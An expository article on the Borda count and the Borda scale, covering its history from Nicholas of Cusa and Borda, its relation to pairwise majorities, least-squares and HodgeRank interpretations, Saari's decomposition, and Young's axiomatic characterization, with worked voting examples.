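# The Borda count and the Borda scale as a summary of many people's rankings

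## How the Borda count turns rankings into a scale

The Borda count combines many people's rankings of the same items into one result. Each voter lists the items from best to worst, and each item earns one point for every item below it on that list. The item with the most points across all the lists wins. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French engineer and mathematician, though a German churchman had described it 350 years earlier. Slovenia elects two members of its National Assembly this way, and many clubs and competitions use some version of it.

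People who study rankings also use the Borda count to place items on a line, called the Borda scale. They divide each item's total by the number of voters and treat the average as the item's position, with the items the group likes best at one end. How well the scale summarizes the rankings depends on what it is used for.

### The table of scores

A *ranking* here orders all m items without ties. A *profile* consists of one ranking from each of n voters. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) defines an item's rank as one plus the number of items the voter prefers to it. An item at rank r therefore has m − r items below it, and this number is its *Borda score* from that voter. The top item scores m − 1 and the bottom item scores 0.

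The scores form a table with a row for each of the n voters and a column for each item. In *Uncovering and displaying the coherent groups of rank data*, Choulakian and Allard (2020) analyze survey rankings in this form and call the row of column averages the *Borda scale*, β. If r_ij is the score that voter i gives to item j, then β_j = (r_1j + r_2j + … + r_nj)/n. One of their data sets holds the preferences of 5,000 people among ten kinds of sushi, so the table has 50,000 entries and β has ten.

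In a small example, five voters rank three items. Three rank them A≻B≻C (A over B over C) and two rank them B≻C≻A.

| Voter | Ranking | A | B | C | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A≻B≻C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | A≻B≻C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | A≻B≻C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | B≻C≻A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | B≻C≻A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| β | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3 |

B comes out on top, A is close behind, and C is a long way down.

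With m items, every row sums to 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2. This is also the number of pairs that can be formed from m items, because ranking them amounts to giving one point to the preferred item in each pair. The β values therefore have the same sum, so their average is always (m − 1)/2 and no item can rise on the scale unless another falls. β measures an item's standing relative to the others in the list, so five people who loathed all three items could produce the same table as five who adored them.

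If every voter reverses their ranking, an item that scored s now scores (m − 1) − s, so β becomes (m − 1) − β. This reverses the order of the items but leaves the gaps between them the same size. In the example, the new values are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.6 for C.

Some accounts give the last place 1 point instead of 0. That adds 1 to every entry in the table and to every β, which gives 2.2, 2.4 and 1.4 here. The order and the gaps stay the same. Doubling all the points would double the gaps but keep the order. So the zero and the unit of the scale are conventions, as they are for temperature.

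Items can tie. Choulakian and Allard give an example in which four voters submit the rankings A≻B≻C, A≻C≻B, B≻A≻C and B≻C≻A. A and B both score 1.25, and C scores 0.5. They take a tie to mean that the group likes the two items equally.

### Head-to-head results

We can also use the five rankings to compare items in pairs. A beats B by 3 votes to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. The *pairwise margin* of one item over another is the share of voters who rank it higher minus the share who rank it lower. A's margin is therefore 0.2 over both B and C, and B's margin over C is 1.

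The *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, is an item that a majority prefers to each of the others. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner and also has the most first places, but B wins the Borda count.

An item's Borda score from one voter is the number of pairs in which that voter prefers it, so its total is the number of votes it gets across all its head-to-head contests. A gets 3 + 3 = 6, B gets 2 + 5 = 7 and C gets 2 + 0 = 2. B loses to A by one vote but finishes ahead because it gets two more votes than A does against C. Condorcet criticized the method for letting votes about C help settle the contest between A and B.

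Many theorists prefer a version of the scale based on margins. Goto and Nakada define the *centred* Borda score of an item as the sum of its majority margins, counted in votes, over all the others. They show that it equals twice the ordinary total, minus n(m − 1), so the two versions always give the same order. Divided by the number of voters, the centred scores in the example are 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and −1.2 for C. A positive score means that the item has collected more than half of the votes in its head-to-head contests taken together.

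There may be no Condorcet winner. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, gives the smallest case, with three voters who rank A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is a *majority cycle*. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) explains voting rules with arrows drawn from the winner to the loser of each contest. A Condorcet winner has only outgoing arrows, but in this cycle every item also has an incoming one. Each item in McLean's profile gets one first place, one second and one last, so β puts all three at exactly 1.

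### Nicholas of Cusa and Borda

The earliest known description of the method dates from 1433–34, when Nicholas of Cusa, a lawyer attending the Church's Council of Basel, proposed a way for the seven prince electors to choose a German king. The proposal appears in *De concordantia catholica*, his book on the reform of Church and empire. Günter Hägele and Friedrich Pukelsheim translate and discuss the passage in *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (2008), edited by Christianson, Izbicki and Bellitto. With ten candidates, each elector receives ten slips of paper, each bearing one name and the numbers 1 to 10. He goes aside and marks the 1 on the slip of the candidate he considers least suitable, the 2 for the next least suitable, and so on up to 10 for the best. Each elector therefore gives 55 points in total, and the seven together give 385. The electors throw their slips into an empty sack.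 A priest reads them out, a teller adds up the numbers beside each name, and the candidate with the highest total wins.

Nicholas claimed that no more perfect method could be found, but he weakened it by adding that an elector who was himself a candidate would not receive the slip with his own name. Hägele and Pukelsheim show how this rule could make the second-best candidate king. Suppose everyone considers one of the seven electors the best candidate. He gets 10 points from each of the other six, for a total of 60. The man everyone considers second best gets 9 points from each of the seven, for a total of 63, and wins. Totals, like the columns of the score table, are comparable only if every voter ranks every item.

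Nicholas knew of an older scheme, proposed in 1299 by the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull, for electing Church officers through a series of two-way contests. The only surviving copy of Llull's text comes from Nicholas's library. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer (2008), in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, believe that Nicholas rejected the scheme deliberately. Hägele and Pukelsheim doubt that he ever worked through it, partly because the copy is full of slips and has none of his usual margin notes. They also see no sign that Borda borrowed from Nicholas. Nicholas's idea seems to have been forgotten until Borda had it again.

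Borda started from a complaint about plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. In the memoir known in English as *On elections by ballot*, he wrote that almost everybody took it for granted that this procedure finds the candidate the voters prefer. He imagined 21 voters, 8 of whom vote for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so that A wins. But the 13 who did not vote for A may all think A the worst of the three, in which case A would lose to either rival by 13 to 8 in a two-way vote. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than both. He thought plurality ballots collect too little information, because they record only each voter's first choice.

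He offered two remedies. In an "election by order of merit", each voter ranks all the candidates. Last place is worth a, the next place up a + b, the next a + 2b, and so on. Borda noted that the values of a and b are arbitrary (though b must be positive) and set both to 1. He gave his 21 voters these rankings: one A≻B≻C, seven A≻C≻B, seven B≻C≻A and six C≻B≻A. The totals are 37 for A, 42 for B and 47 for C, which reverses the plurality order. If the same voters had been asked to name the worst candidate instead of the best, A would also have come first, with 13 votes.

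The other remedy is to hold a separate election for every pair of candidates and add up each candidate's votes. Borda proved that this gives the same ranking. With three candidates, suppose one has y first places, x second places and z last places. The order-of-merit total is 3y + 2x + z. Since y + x + z is the number of voters n, this equals 2y + x + n. In the paired elections, the same candidate wins two votes from each voter who put them first, one from each voter who put them second and none from the others, for a total of 2y + x. The two totals differ by n, which is the same for every candidate. In Borda's example the paired votes are 16, 21 and 26. Barnett (2020) points out in *The French Connection* that adding 21, the number of voters, to each gives the order-of-merit totals of 37, 42 and 47. Borda recommended the ranked ballot because the number of paired elections soon becomes unmanageable,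 reaching 45 with ten candidates.

In Borda's example, C is also the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by 13 to 8. Barnett observes that Borda did not remark on this. The Borda count and the head-to-head majorities therefore agree in the example Borda used to recommend his method, unlike in the five-voter profile above.

He did ask how large a plurality must be to guarantee the leader the highest Borda total. The worst case for the leader is a single rival who takes all the other first places and comes second on every ballot that the leader tops, while everyone else puts the leader last. The leader then needs more than (m − 1)/m of the first places. That means more than two thirds with three candidates, more than three quarters with four, and all of them once there are at least as many candidates as voters. The five-voter profile is an example of this worst case. A has 60 per cent of the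 first places, which is short of two thirds, and loses. If one of the two dissenters voted with the majority instead, A would win by 8 points to 6.

It is uncertain when Borda first presented his method. His memoir appeared in the French Academy of Sciences' volume for 1781, published in 1784, and a footnote in it dates the ideas to a presentation on 16 June 1770. McLean accepts the earlier date and adds that the minutes of that meeting record no discussion. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784*, examined the Academy's registers and reports that no historian has found any archival trace of a 1770 memoir. The registers do show that Borda read a paper on elections on 21 July 1784, a week after Condorcet had announced his own book on the subject. Condorcet edited the Academy's publications, and Brian argues that he added Borda's paper to the volume then in press so that nothing would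 delay his own book. Barnett, writing after McLean, knew of no evidence for the 1770 date beyond the printed claim. Brian nonetheless thinks it realistic that Borda had raised the matter around 1770, when the Academy was arguing about its own reform. The Academy's successor, the Institut de France, used the method to elect its members from 1796 to 1800.

### Three readings of β

People can agree on how to compute β and still disagree about what the numbers represent. They can serve as a rule for choosing a winner, as an estimate of an order that exists independently of the vote, or as a measurement in which the distances matter as well as the order. Borda writes of the voters' wish and the candidates' merit, which is consistent with all three interpretations.

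Someone who wants only a rule needs to know which item has the highest β, which in the example is B. There is no further fact for the result to match, so they judge the rule by how it treats voters and candidates and how well it resists manipulation. McLean and colleagues think that Nicholas of Cusa saw voting this way. His electors were princes with rival territorial interests, so an elector who ranked another's favourite last was not making a mistake.

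Llull's electors, by contrast, were trying to work out which candidate God wanted, and each vote was a fallible judgement about that. This view assumes a *latent order*, an unobserved ordering of the items behind the voters' differing rankings, which β may or may not match. How well it does depends largely on why the voters disagree. If they all see the same order with independent errors, averaging should cancel a good part of the error, but if they belong to two camps that want different things, the average may describe neither. In the five-voter example, the order on the scale is B≻A≻C, which none of the voters submitted. That alone is weak evidence of camps, since with ten items hardly anyone's ranking will match the average (in the sushi data no single ranking occurs more than three times among 5,000 people). But here the voters form two solid blocs, so it is doubtful that the difference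 between them is noise. Choulakian and Allard sort the voters into groups first, and take β to summarise a latent variable only within a group whose rankings point the same way.

Reading β as a measure of strength of preference requires a further assumption, that the steps between neighbouring places are equal. The distance from B down to A is 0.2 and the distance from A down to C is 0.8. The first figure means that, on an average ballot, B has 0.2 more items below it than A has. These distances don't show that the group's preference for A over C is four times as strong as its preference for B over A, because the ballots contain no information about the size of the steps. The Academy's summary of the memoir comes close to making that claim when it describes the step between neighbouring places as "the unit or the degree of merit". Borda made the steps equal because he saw no reason to suppose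 that a voter placed the middle candidate nearer to one neighbour than to the other.

The choice of winner also depends on that assumption. Suppose voters care much more about their favourite than about the rest, so a first place is worth 4 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A then wins on the five ballots, with 12 points to B's 11.

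## What the Borda scale keeps and discards, in exact terms

Computing β from the ballots discards information in two steps. The first reduces the full rankings to head-to-head margins, and the second reduces those margins to one number per item.

### From rankings to margins

For any number of items, an item's Borda total is the number of votes it wins across all its head-to-head contests. The score r_ij is the number of the m − 1 rivals that voter i ranks below item j. Adding these scores over all n voters gives the total nβ_j, to which each rival k contributes the number of voters who rank j above k.

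Write d_jk for the pairwise margin of j over k. Goto and Nakada's relation between ordinary and centred scores, divided by n, then becomes

β_j = (m − 1)/2 + ½ × (the sum of d_jk over all rivals k).

In *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case*, Camps, Mora and Saumell (2009) give the equivalent formula for average ranks and trace it to Borda.

The margins alone therefore determine β, so two profiles with the same margins have the same scale even if their ballots differ. The formula also limits how far the Borda count can depart from the majority results. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so its β lies above the midpoint (m − 1)/2, while an item that loses every contest has a β below the midpoint and so can never finish ahead of a Condorcet winner.

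### The line that fits the margins best

A set of m items has m(m − 1)/2 pairs but only m positions on a line, so the positions usually cannot reproduce every margin. In the five-voter example, where three voters rank A≻B≻C and two rank B≻C≻A, A's margin over B is 0.2 and B's margin over C is 1. If margins were distances on a line, A would be 1.2 ahead of C, but A's margin over C is only 0.2.

The least-squares method looks for the best compromise. Give each item a number s_j and choose the numbers that make the sum of (d_jk − (s_j − s_k))² over all pairs as small as possible. Only the differences matter, so let the s values sum to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to s_j to zero makes the sum of j's margins equal to (m − 1)s_j minus the sum of all the other s values. That other sum is −s_j, so the right-hand side is ms_j. The left-hand side is 2β_j − (m − 1), from the formula above.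 Hence

s_j = (2β_j − (m − 1))/m.

The best-fitting numbers are the Borda scale with a different zero and unit. Multiplying the gap in β between two items by 2/m therefore gives the margin that the fit predicts between them, with no assumption about strength of preference. If the margins are exact differences between numbers assigned to the items, the fit recovers the margins without error. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, list a theorem by Barzilai and Golany in which this recovery is one of the properties that uniquely determine the normalized Borda scores.

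In the five-voter example, s is 0.133 for A, 0.267 for B and −0.4 for C.

| Pair | Margin | Difference in s | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | −0.133 | 0.333 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| C over A | −0.2 | −0.533 | 0.333 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, each by 1/3. A's majority over B comes entirely from this cycle, because the line puts A 0.133 behind B and the cycle adds 0.333 in A's favor, leaving A ahead by 0.2. A majority contradicts the order of β on a pair only when the remainder for that pair has the opposite sign to the difference in s and is larger in size.

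The remainder has to be cyclic because the fit accounts for the entire sum of each item's margins. The margins left over for each item therefore sum to zero, with any positive ones balanced by negative ones. In *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999), the mathematician Donald Saari describes the three-item case geometrically. The margins of A over B, B over C and C over A are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Margins that are exact differences sum to zero, and the points with that property form a plane through the cube's centre. The Borda result is the nearest point on that plane, found by subtracting the average of the three coordinates from each, which here is (0.2 + 1 − 0.2)/3 = 1/3.

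A profile can have a cyclic remainder without having a majority cycle. The five-voter example does, and Saari points out that even a unanimous profile does. If everyone ranks A≻B≻C, all three margins are 1, but on a line A's lead over C would have to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The best-fitting scores are 0.667, 0 and −0.667, and they leave a cycle of 1/3, the same as in the five-voter example. Part of the remainder arises because a margin cannot exceed 1, however far apart two items are.

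### HodgeRank

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, start from the least-squares problem and obtain the Borda count as a special case. Their method, HodgeRank, is meant for data such as film ratings, where most people have judged only a few of the items. It weights each pair's squared error by the number of people who compared the two items, so pairs that nobody compared drop out. Solving m linear equations then gives the best s. If everyone ranks everything, the weights are equal and the solution is the one above. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) notes that the ordinary Borda count needs complete and balanced data.

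Missing comparisons can change the winner. Suppose nobody in the five-voter example had compared A with C. Counting votes would give B 7, A 3 and C 0, but B would be in two contests, while A and C would be in only one each. HodgeRank places A 0.2 above B and B 1 above C, so s is 0.467 for A, 0.267 for B and −0.733 for C, and A comes first.

Jiang and colleagues regard the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They split the remainder into a *curl* part, which contains inconsistencies around triples of items, like the cycle above, and a *harmonic* part, which contains inconsistencies around longer loops with no complete triples. Such a loop arises when four items form a ring and people have compared each one only with its two neighbours. With complete rankings there is no harmonic part, because every long loop breaks up into triples. The split helps show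 which comparisons to trust. If food lovers' combined preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first, then the order of the two groups is reliable but the order within each group is not.

The size of the remainder can be misleading. It was zero when nobody compared A with C, but only because there was no loop left to check. Even if everyone submits the same ranking of m items, the remainder holds a share (m − 2)/(3m) of the total squared margin, which is 0.11 with three items and 0.22 with six.

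Those figures put one of Jiang and colleagues' own results in a better light. They ranked six films using Netflix ratings, comparing two films only where the same customer had rated both in the same month. Using the share of customers who rated one film higher, minus the share who rated it lower, they report that the remainder held 0.30 of the total. That is not far above the 0.22 for six items in a unanimous profile, and the five-voter example comes to 0.31. (They also report 1.15 for a version based on ratios of ratings. A least-squares remainder can't exceed 1, since setting every s to zero already achieves 1, so these figures deserve some caution.)

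Their pair-by-pair check is more informative. It divides the average cyclic flow around a triple by the difference in s between two of its items. If the result is above 1 in absolute value, the order of those two items is doubtful. Among the six films, only the pair *Witness* and *October Sky* failed, with values of 3.6 and 4.1 in two triples. In the five-voter example, only the pair A and B fails, with 0.333/0.133 = 2.5.

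### Saari's four parts

HodgeRank starts from margins, so it cannot show what information was lost in converting the rankings to margins. Saari instead decomposes the profile itself. Three items have six possible rankings, so a profile is a list of six numbers, one for each ranking. Saari writes this list as the sum of four simpler lists, which may contain negative entries representing voters to subtract.

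- The *constant* part has the same number of voters for every ranking.
- The *basic* part is built from lists that favour one item, adding a voter to each ranking with that item first and subtracting one from each ranking with it last.
- The *reversal* part is built from lists that add a voter to each ranking with a given item first or last and subtract two from each ranking with it in the middle.
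- The *cyclic* part adds equal numbers to A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B and subtracts the same number from the other three rankings, or the other way round.

The basic and reversal parts each take two numbers to specify, and the cyclic and constant parts each take one, six in all. The parts are at right angles to one another, so every profile splits in exactly one way. Here is the split for the five voters, in sixths of a voter, with each ranking next to its reverse.

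| Ranking | Voters | Basic | Reversal | Cyclic | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 18 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C≻B≻A | 0 | −4 | 4 | −5 | 5 |
| B≻C≻A | 12 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A≻C≻B | 0 | −1 | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| B≻A≻C | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| C≻A≻B | 0 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |

In the reversal part, a ranking and its reverse always have the same entry. They cancel in every head-to-head contest, so this part has no effect on majorities. They also cancel in the Borda count, because together they give every item 2 points, either 2 + 0 for a first and a last place or 1 + 1 for two middle places. No other scoring rule gives every item the same total. If first place is worth 1 point, the middle s and last place 0, the reversal list for an item adds 2(1 − 2s) points to its score and subtracts 1 − 2s from each of the others, and these amounts are zero only when s is one half.

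In the cyclic part, every item has the same number of voters in each of the three places, so all scoring rules produce a tie, while the head-to-head contests form a cycle. On the basic part, all scoring rules and pairwise majorities give the same order. The Borda order therefore depends only on the basic part, a result Bargagliotti and Saari restate in *Symmetry of Nonparametric Statistical Tests on Three Samples*. Other scoring rules depend on the basic and reversal parts, and pairwise majorities on the basic and cyclic parts. Whether a voting rule ought to disregard cycles is disputed, as the constructed elections discussed later illustrate.

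A gets the most first places from the five voters, one more than B, and also beats B head-to-head by one vote. In the decomposition, these two leads come from different parts of the profile. In the plurality count, the basic part puts B half a vote ahead of A, and the reversal part moves A up by 1.5 votes relative to B. In the head-to-head contest, the basic part puts B two thirds of a vote ahead, and the cyclic part moves A up by one and two thirds.

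The same method explains Borda's example against plurality voting. Of the 21 voters, 8 ranked A first, 7 ranked B first and 6 ranked C first. The constant part gives each candidate 7. The basic part adds −2.5, 0 and 2.5 to A, B and C, which favours C. The reversal part adds 3.5, 0 and −3.5, just enough to put A on top. The reversal part is large because A comes first on 8 ballots, last on 13 and in the middle on none.

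Changing the points for second place can produce three different winners from the same ballots. *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with eleven voters in which the candidates' totals are 5, 2 + 7s and 4 + 4s, where s is the number of points for second place. The first candidate wins when s is 0, the third wins when s is 1/2 (the Borda count), and the second wins when s is 1. These changes of winner all come from the reversal part. The paper treats each scoring rule as a matrix that multiplies the list of votes, so the rule discards the lists that the matrix turns into zeros. The Borda count discards no more than plurality voting does, since each keeps the number of voters and two other numbers from a three-item profile, though not the same two.

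### The ranking closest to the voters

β also solves a second least-squares problem, this time measured against the ballots themselves. Treat each ballot as a point whose coordinates are the scores it gives to the m items. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) gives the standard proof, in terms of ranks, that the average of these points is the single point with the smallest mean squared distance to the ballots. In terms of scores, that average is β.

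But β is usually not itself a ranking, since its values need not be 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose that a summary has to be a ranking, with scores t_1 to t_m. The sum to minimize is then (r_ij − t_j)² over all voters and items. Multiply out the square. The r² terms don't depend on the choice of ranking, and neither does the sum of the t² terms, because every ranking uses the same scores 0 to m − 1. Only −2n times the sum of β_j t_j can change. If j has a higher β than k but a lower place in the summary, swapping them lowers the total by 2n(β_j − β_k)(t_k − t_j). The smallest total therefore belongs to the ranking that follows the order of β. (If some items tie on β, several rankings share the minimum.)

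A score is m minus a rank, so squared differences are the same for scores and ranks. Statisticians call the sum of squared rank differences the Spearman distance. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) describes it as an unnormalized version of Spearman's rank correlation.

For the five voters, the total squared distance is 10 for the Borda order B≻A≻C and 12 for A≻B≻C, so the Borda order is closer. Without squaring, the totals are 10 and 8, and A≻B≻C is closer. The result changes because squaring makes one error of two places count as much as four errors of one place, and A≻B≻C puts A two places too high for each of the two dissenters.

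Another way to measure distance is to count the pairs that two rankings order differently. *Kemeny's rule* gives the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. For the five voters it is A≻B≻C, which has 4 disagreements, compared with 5 for B≻A≻C. Jiang and colleagues show that their least-squares problem also gives Kemeny's rule if the fitted margins can only be 1 or −1. That restriction makes the problem NP-hard even with only four voters, meaning that no fast general method is known. They also quote a theorem by Saari and Merlin that the Borda order always places Kemeny's top item above Kemeny's bottom item, that Kemeny's order does the same for Borda's top and bottom items, and that the two orders need not match in any other way.

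The spread of β also determines the mean squared distance from the ballots to β. Every ballot lies at the same squared distance, m(m² − 1)/12, from the central point where all items score (m − 1)/2. The mean squared distance from the ballots to β is this constant minus the squared distance from β to the central point. For the five voters it is 2 − 0.56 = 1.44. A wider scale therefore means that the ballots lie closer to their average. The mean squared distance measures how much the voters disagree, but not the pattern of their disagreement.

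### Ten items, nine numbers

Ten items can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. The shares of voters who choose each ranking must sum to 1, so 3,628,799 of them are free to vary. There are 45 margins, one for each pair of items. The ten β values must sum to 45, so nine of them are free to vary.

| Items | Free shares in the profile | Margins | Free values of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | 6 | 3 |
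| 5 | 119 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 45 | 9 |

*Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) describes how, for any number of items, the margins split uniquely into a part given by differences between item scores and a cyclic part built from triples. With ten items, the first part takes 9 numbers and the cyclic part takes 36. Most of the information is lost earlier, when the rankings are reduced to margins. A real profile has far less information to lose than the table suggests, because 5,000 voters can submit at most 5,000 of the 3.6 million possible rankings. But those rankings can still have a structure that nine numbers cannot represent.

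Suppose that 50 voters rank A≻B≻C≻D and 50 rank D≻C≻B≻A. The first camp gives the items 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the second gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3, so every item has β = 1.5. Every item also has β = 1.5 when all 24 possible rankings are equally common, and 100 people ranking at random would come close, with each β typically within about 0.1 of that value. The β values therefore don't distinguish two unanimous but exactly opposed camps from a profile with no pattern. The mean squared distance from the ballots to β doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 5 both for the two camps and for equally common rankings, the largest value possible with four items.

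The margins are all zero in both profiles, so Kemeny's rule and HodgeRank cannot recover the difference either. Counting first places reveals it here, because A and D get 50 each and B and C get none, but this doesn't work in general. If four equal groups rank A≻B≻C≻D, D≻C≻B≻A, B≻A≻D≻C and C≻D≻A≻B, each item comes first, second, third and last equally often, so every scoring rule produces a tie. Every head-to-head contest is also tied, yet all the voters place A next to B and C next to D. This cannot happen with three items. Bargagliotti and Saari state that if every scoring rule and every head-to-head contest produces a tie, the six possible rankings must be equally common.

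A less even split may be more misleading, because the scale then shows a definite order. If 60 per cent of voters rank A≻B≻C≻D and 40 per cent rank the reverse, the β values are 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. The same values result if 20 per cent of voters rank A≻B≻C≻D and the other 80 per cent are spread evenly over all 24 rankings. The pairwise margins also match, with each item beating every lower one by 0.2. The same scale could therefore come from two opposed camps or from a weak overall lean among voters who mostly share no preference.

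The two cases differ in the full score table. With opposed camps, each voter's scores for A and D sum to 3, so anyone who ranks A high ranks D low. When most voters rank at random, the two scores are only loosely related. The tests for opposed groups in survey data, described later, rely on such patterns within rows, which column averages cannot show.

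## Axioms that single out the Borda count

Many rules could turn a profile into a result, so anyone who ranks items by β needs a reason to prefer that rule to the others. Theorists often look for that reason in axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. They list several axioms and prove that only one rule satisfies them all. Anyone who rejects that rule must also reject at least one of the axioms.

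### Young's theorem

The mathematician H. Peyton Young proved the best-known theorem of this kind for the Borda count in 1974. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) presents it alongside related results. The theorem covers rules that pick a set of winners from any profile, usually one item but more in a tie. The list of items is fixed, but the number of voters can vary. Here g(P) denotes the set of winners in profile P, and P + Q denotes the profile formed by merging the separate groups of voters in P and Q.

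- *Neutrality*: the names of the items don't matter. If σ relabels the items on every ballot, then g(σP) = σ(g(P)).
- *Consistency*: if two groups have any winners in common, those items are exactly the winners when the groups merge. If g(P) ∩ g(Q) is not empty, then g(P + Q) = g(P) ∩ g(Q).
- *Faithfulness*: a lone voter gets their favourite. If P is a single ballot with x on top, then g(P) = {x}.
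- *Cancellation*: if every head-to-head contest is tied, all the items tie. If d_jk = 0 for every pair, then g(P) contains every item.

The Borda count is the only rule with all four properties. Checking that it has them is easy, since totals add up when groups merge, and zero margins put every item at β = (m − 1)/2. Young did not have to assume *anonymity*, the condition that all voters count alike, because it follows from these four.

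### How the proof works

The proof has three steps. The first two follow Young's algebraic approach, and the third adapts a device that Goto and Nakada use for a related theorem.

First, the winners depend only on the margins. Suppose P and Q have the same margins, and let −P be P with every ballot reversed. Every head-to-head contest is tied in both P + (−P) and Q + (−P), so by cancellation every item wins in each. Now merge P, Q and −P. By consistency, the winners are g(P) if we group the ballots as P + (Q + (−P)), and g(Q) if we group them as Q + (P + (−P)). So g(P) = g(Q). Anonymity follows, because exchanging two voters' ballots doesn't change the margins.

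Second, cycles have no effect. Take a profile whose only nonzero margins are A over B, B over C and C over A, all equal. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves these margins unchanged, so by neutrality A, B and C either all win or all lose. The remaining items also win or lose together. Swapping the names B and C reverses the cycle but gives the same set of winners. The profile and its reverse therefore agree on the winners, and by consistency so does the merged group. But every contest in the merged group is tied, so every item wins there, and hence every item wins in the original cycle. Adding a cycle to another profile then changes nothing. Margins consist of a cyclic part and a part given by differences in β, so only β can affect the winners. (Some of these profiles would need fractions of voters, but consistency also means that duplicating every voter leaves the winners unchanged.)

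Third, the items with the highest β win. Suppose everyone in a group puts x last and all orders of the other items are equally common. By neutrality, the group elects x alone, everything except x, or everything. The reversed group, in which everyone puts x first, elects x alone by faithfulness and consistency. If x also won in the first group, the two groups together would elect x alone by consistency. But all their contests are tied, so everything must win. The first group therefore vetoes x and elects everything else. Any profile has the same centred Borda scores, up to a multiple, as a collection of such veto groups, each sized in proportion to how far the item it vetoes falls short of the highest β. By consistency, the winners are the items that no group vetoes, which are those with the highest β.

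The five-voter profile, with three voters for A≻B≻C and two for B≻C≻A, illustrates the last step. If we triple it, the centred totals are 6 for A, 12 for B and −18 for C. Twelve voters would give the same totals if two put A last, ten put C last, and each group split evenly over its other two items. The group of two elects B and C in a tie, and the group of ten elects A and B in a tie, so B wins because it is the only item both groups elect.

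### What plurality and majority rules give up

Plurality voting violates cancellation when two voters rank the candidates A≻B≻C and C≻B≻A. All three pairwise contests are tied, but A and C win with one first place each, while B has none.

Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner violate consistency. In the five-voter profile, such a rule elects A. Suppose six more voters submit A≻C≻B, C≻B≻A and B≻A≻C, two voters for each. These rankings form a cycle, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all items alike must declare a three-way tie. Consistency then requires A to win when the two groups merge. But among all eleven voters, B beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so B is the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect B.

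Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, show that no tie-breaking method avoids the problem. Suppose the rule elects A from any n voters without a Condorcet winner. Some other item B beats A by k votes. Add n + k voters who rank A first and B second, and n voters who rank B first and A second, all with the same order below that. A is the Condorcet winner among the new voters, so consistency makes A the sole winner overall. But A and B now tie head-to-head and both beat everything else, so a Condorcet rule has to elect both. Counting the original group twice makes B beat A outright.

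Faithfulness only rules out two alternatives to the Borda count. Bubboloni and Gori (2022) show in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* that, for rankings, the other three axioms allow only the Borda count, the Borda count upside down, and a rule under which everything always ties. They also show that the same axioms lead to plurality or approval voting when the ballots have a suitably simpler form. If voters can only name one item, the Borda count and plurality coincide. Plurality conflicts with cancellation only when voters have ranked the other items and the rule ignores those rankings.

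### Consistency leaves only the points to choose

Consistency almost forces a rule to add up points. John Smith in 1973 and Young shortly afterwards proved that a rule that treats all voters alike and all items alike is consistent only if it is a scoring rule, or a series of scoring rules in which each one breaks the ties left by the one before. Merlin gives the proof for rules that produce a whole ranking. The profiles for which the rule ranks A above B form a convex set, because merging two of them gives another, and the same is true of the profiles for which it ranks B above A. A flat boundary separates the two sets, and its coefficients are the points for each rank.

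A further condition, *continuity*, excludes the series. Suppose a rule counts first places and breaks ties by second places. If equal numbers of voters submit A≻B≻C and B≻C≻A, B wins on second places, but if the first group is even slightly larger, A wins. Continuity rules out such jumps. The points still don't have to fall from one rank to the next, so a rule that gives the most points for last place would satisfy all the conditions so far.

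Cancellation, or something like it, then determines the spacing of the points. Saari's decomposition, described above, shows that with three items the Borda count is the only scoring rule under which a ranking and its reverse cancel out. This argument doesn't extend to longer lists. With four items, for example, points of 10, 6, 4 and 0 also give every item the same total, 10, from A≻B≻C≻D and D≻C≻B≻A. The argument also fails when other kinds of rules are allowed, since reversing all the ballots also reverses the result of Kemeny's rule. Kit and Ben Fine's theorem, which Chebotarev and Shamis list in their survey, includes a reversal axiom but also needs a separate condition on the extreme items.

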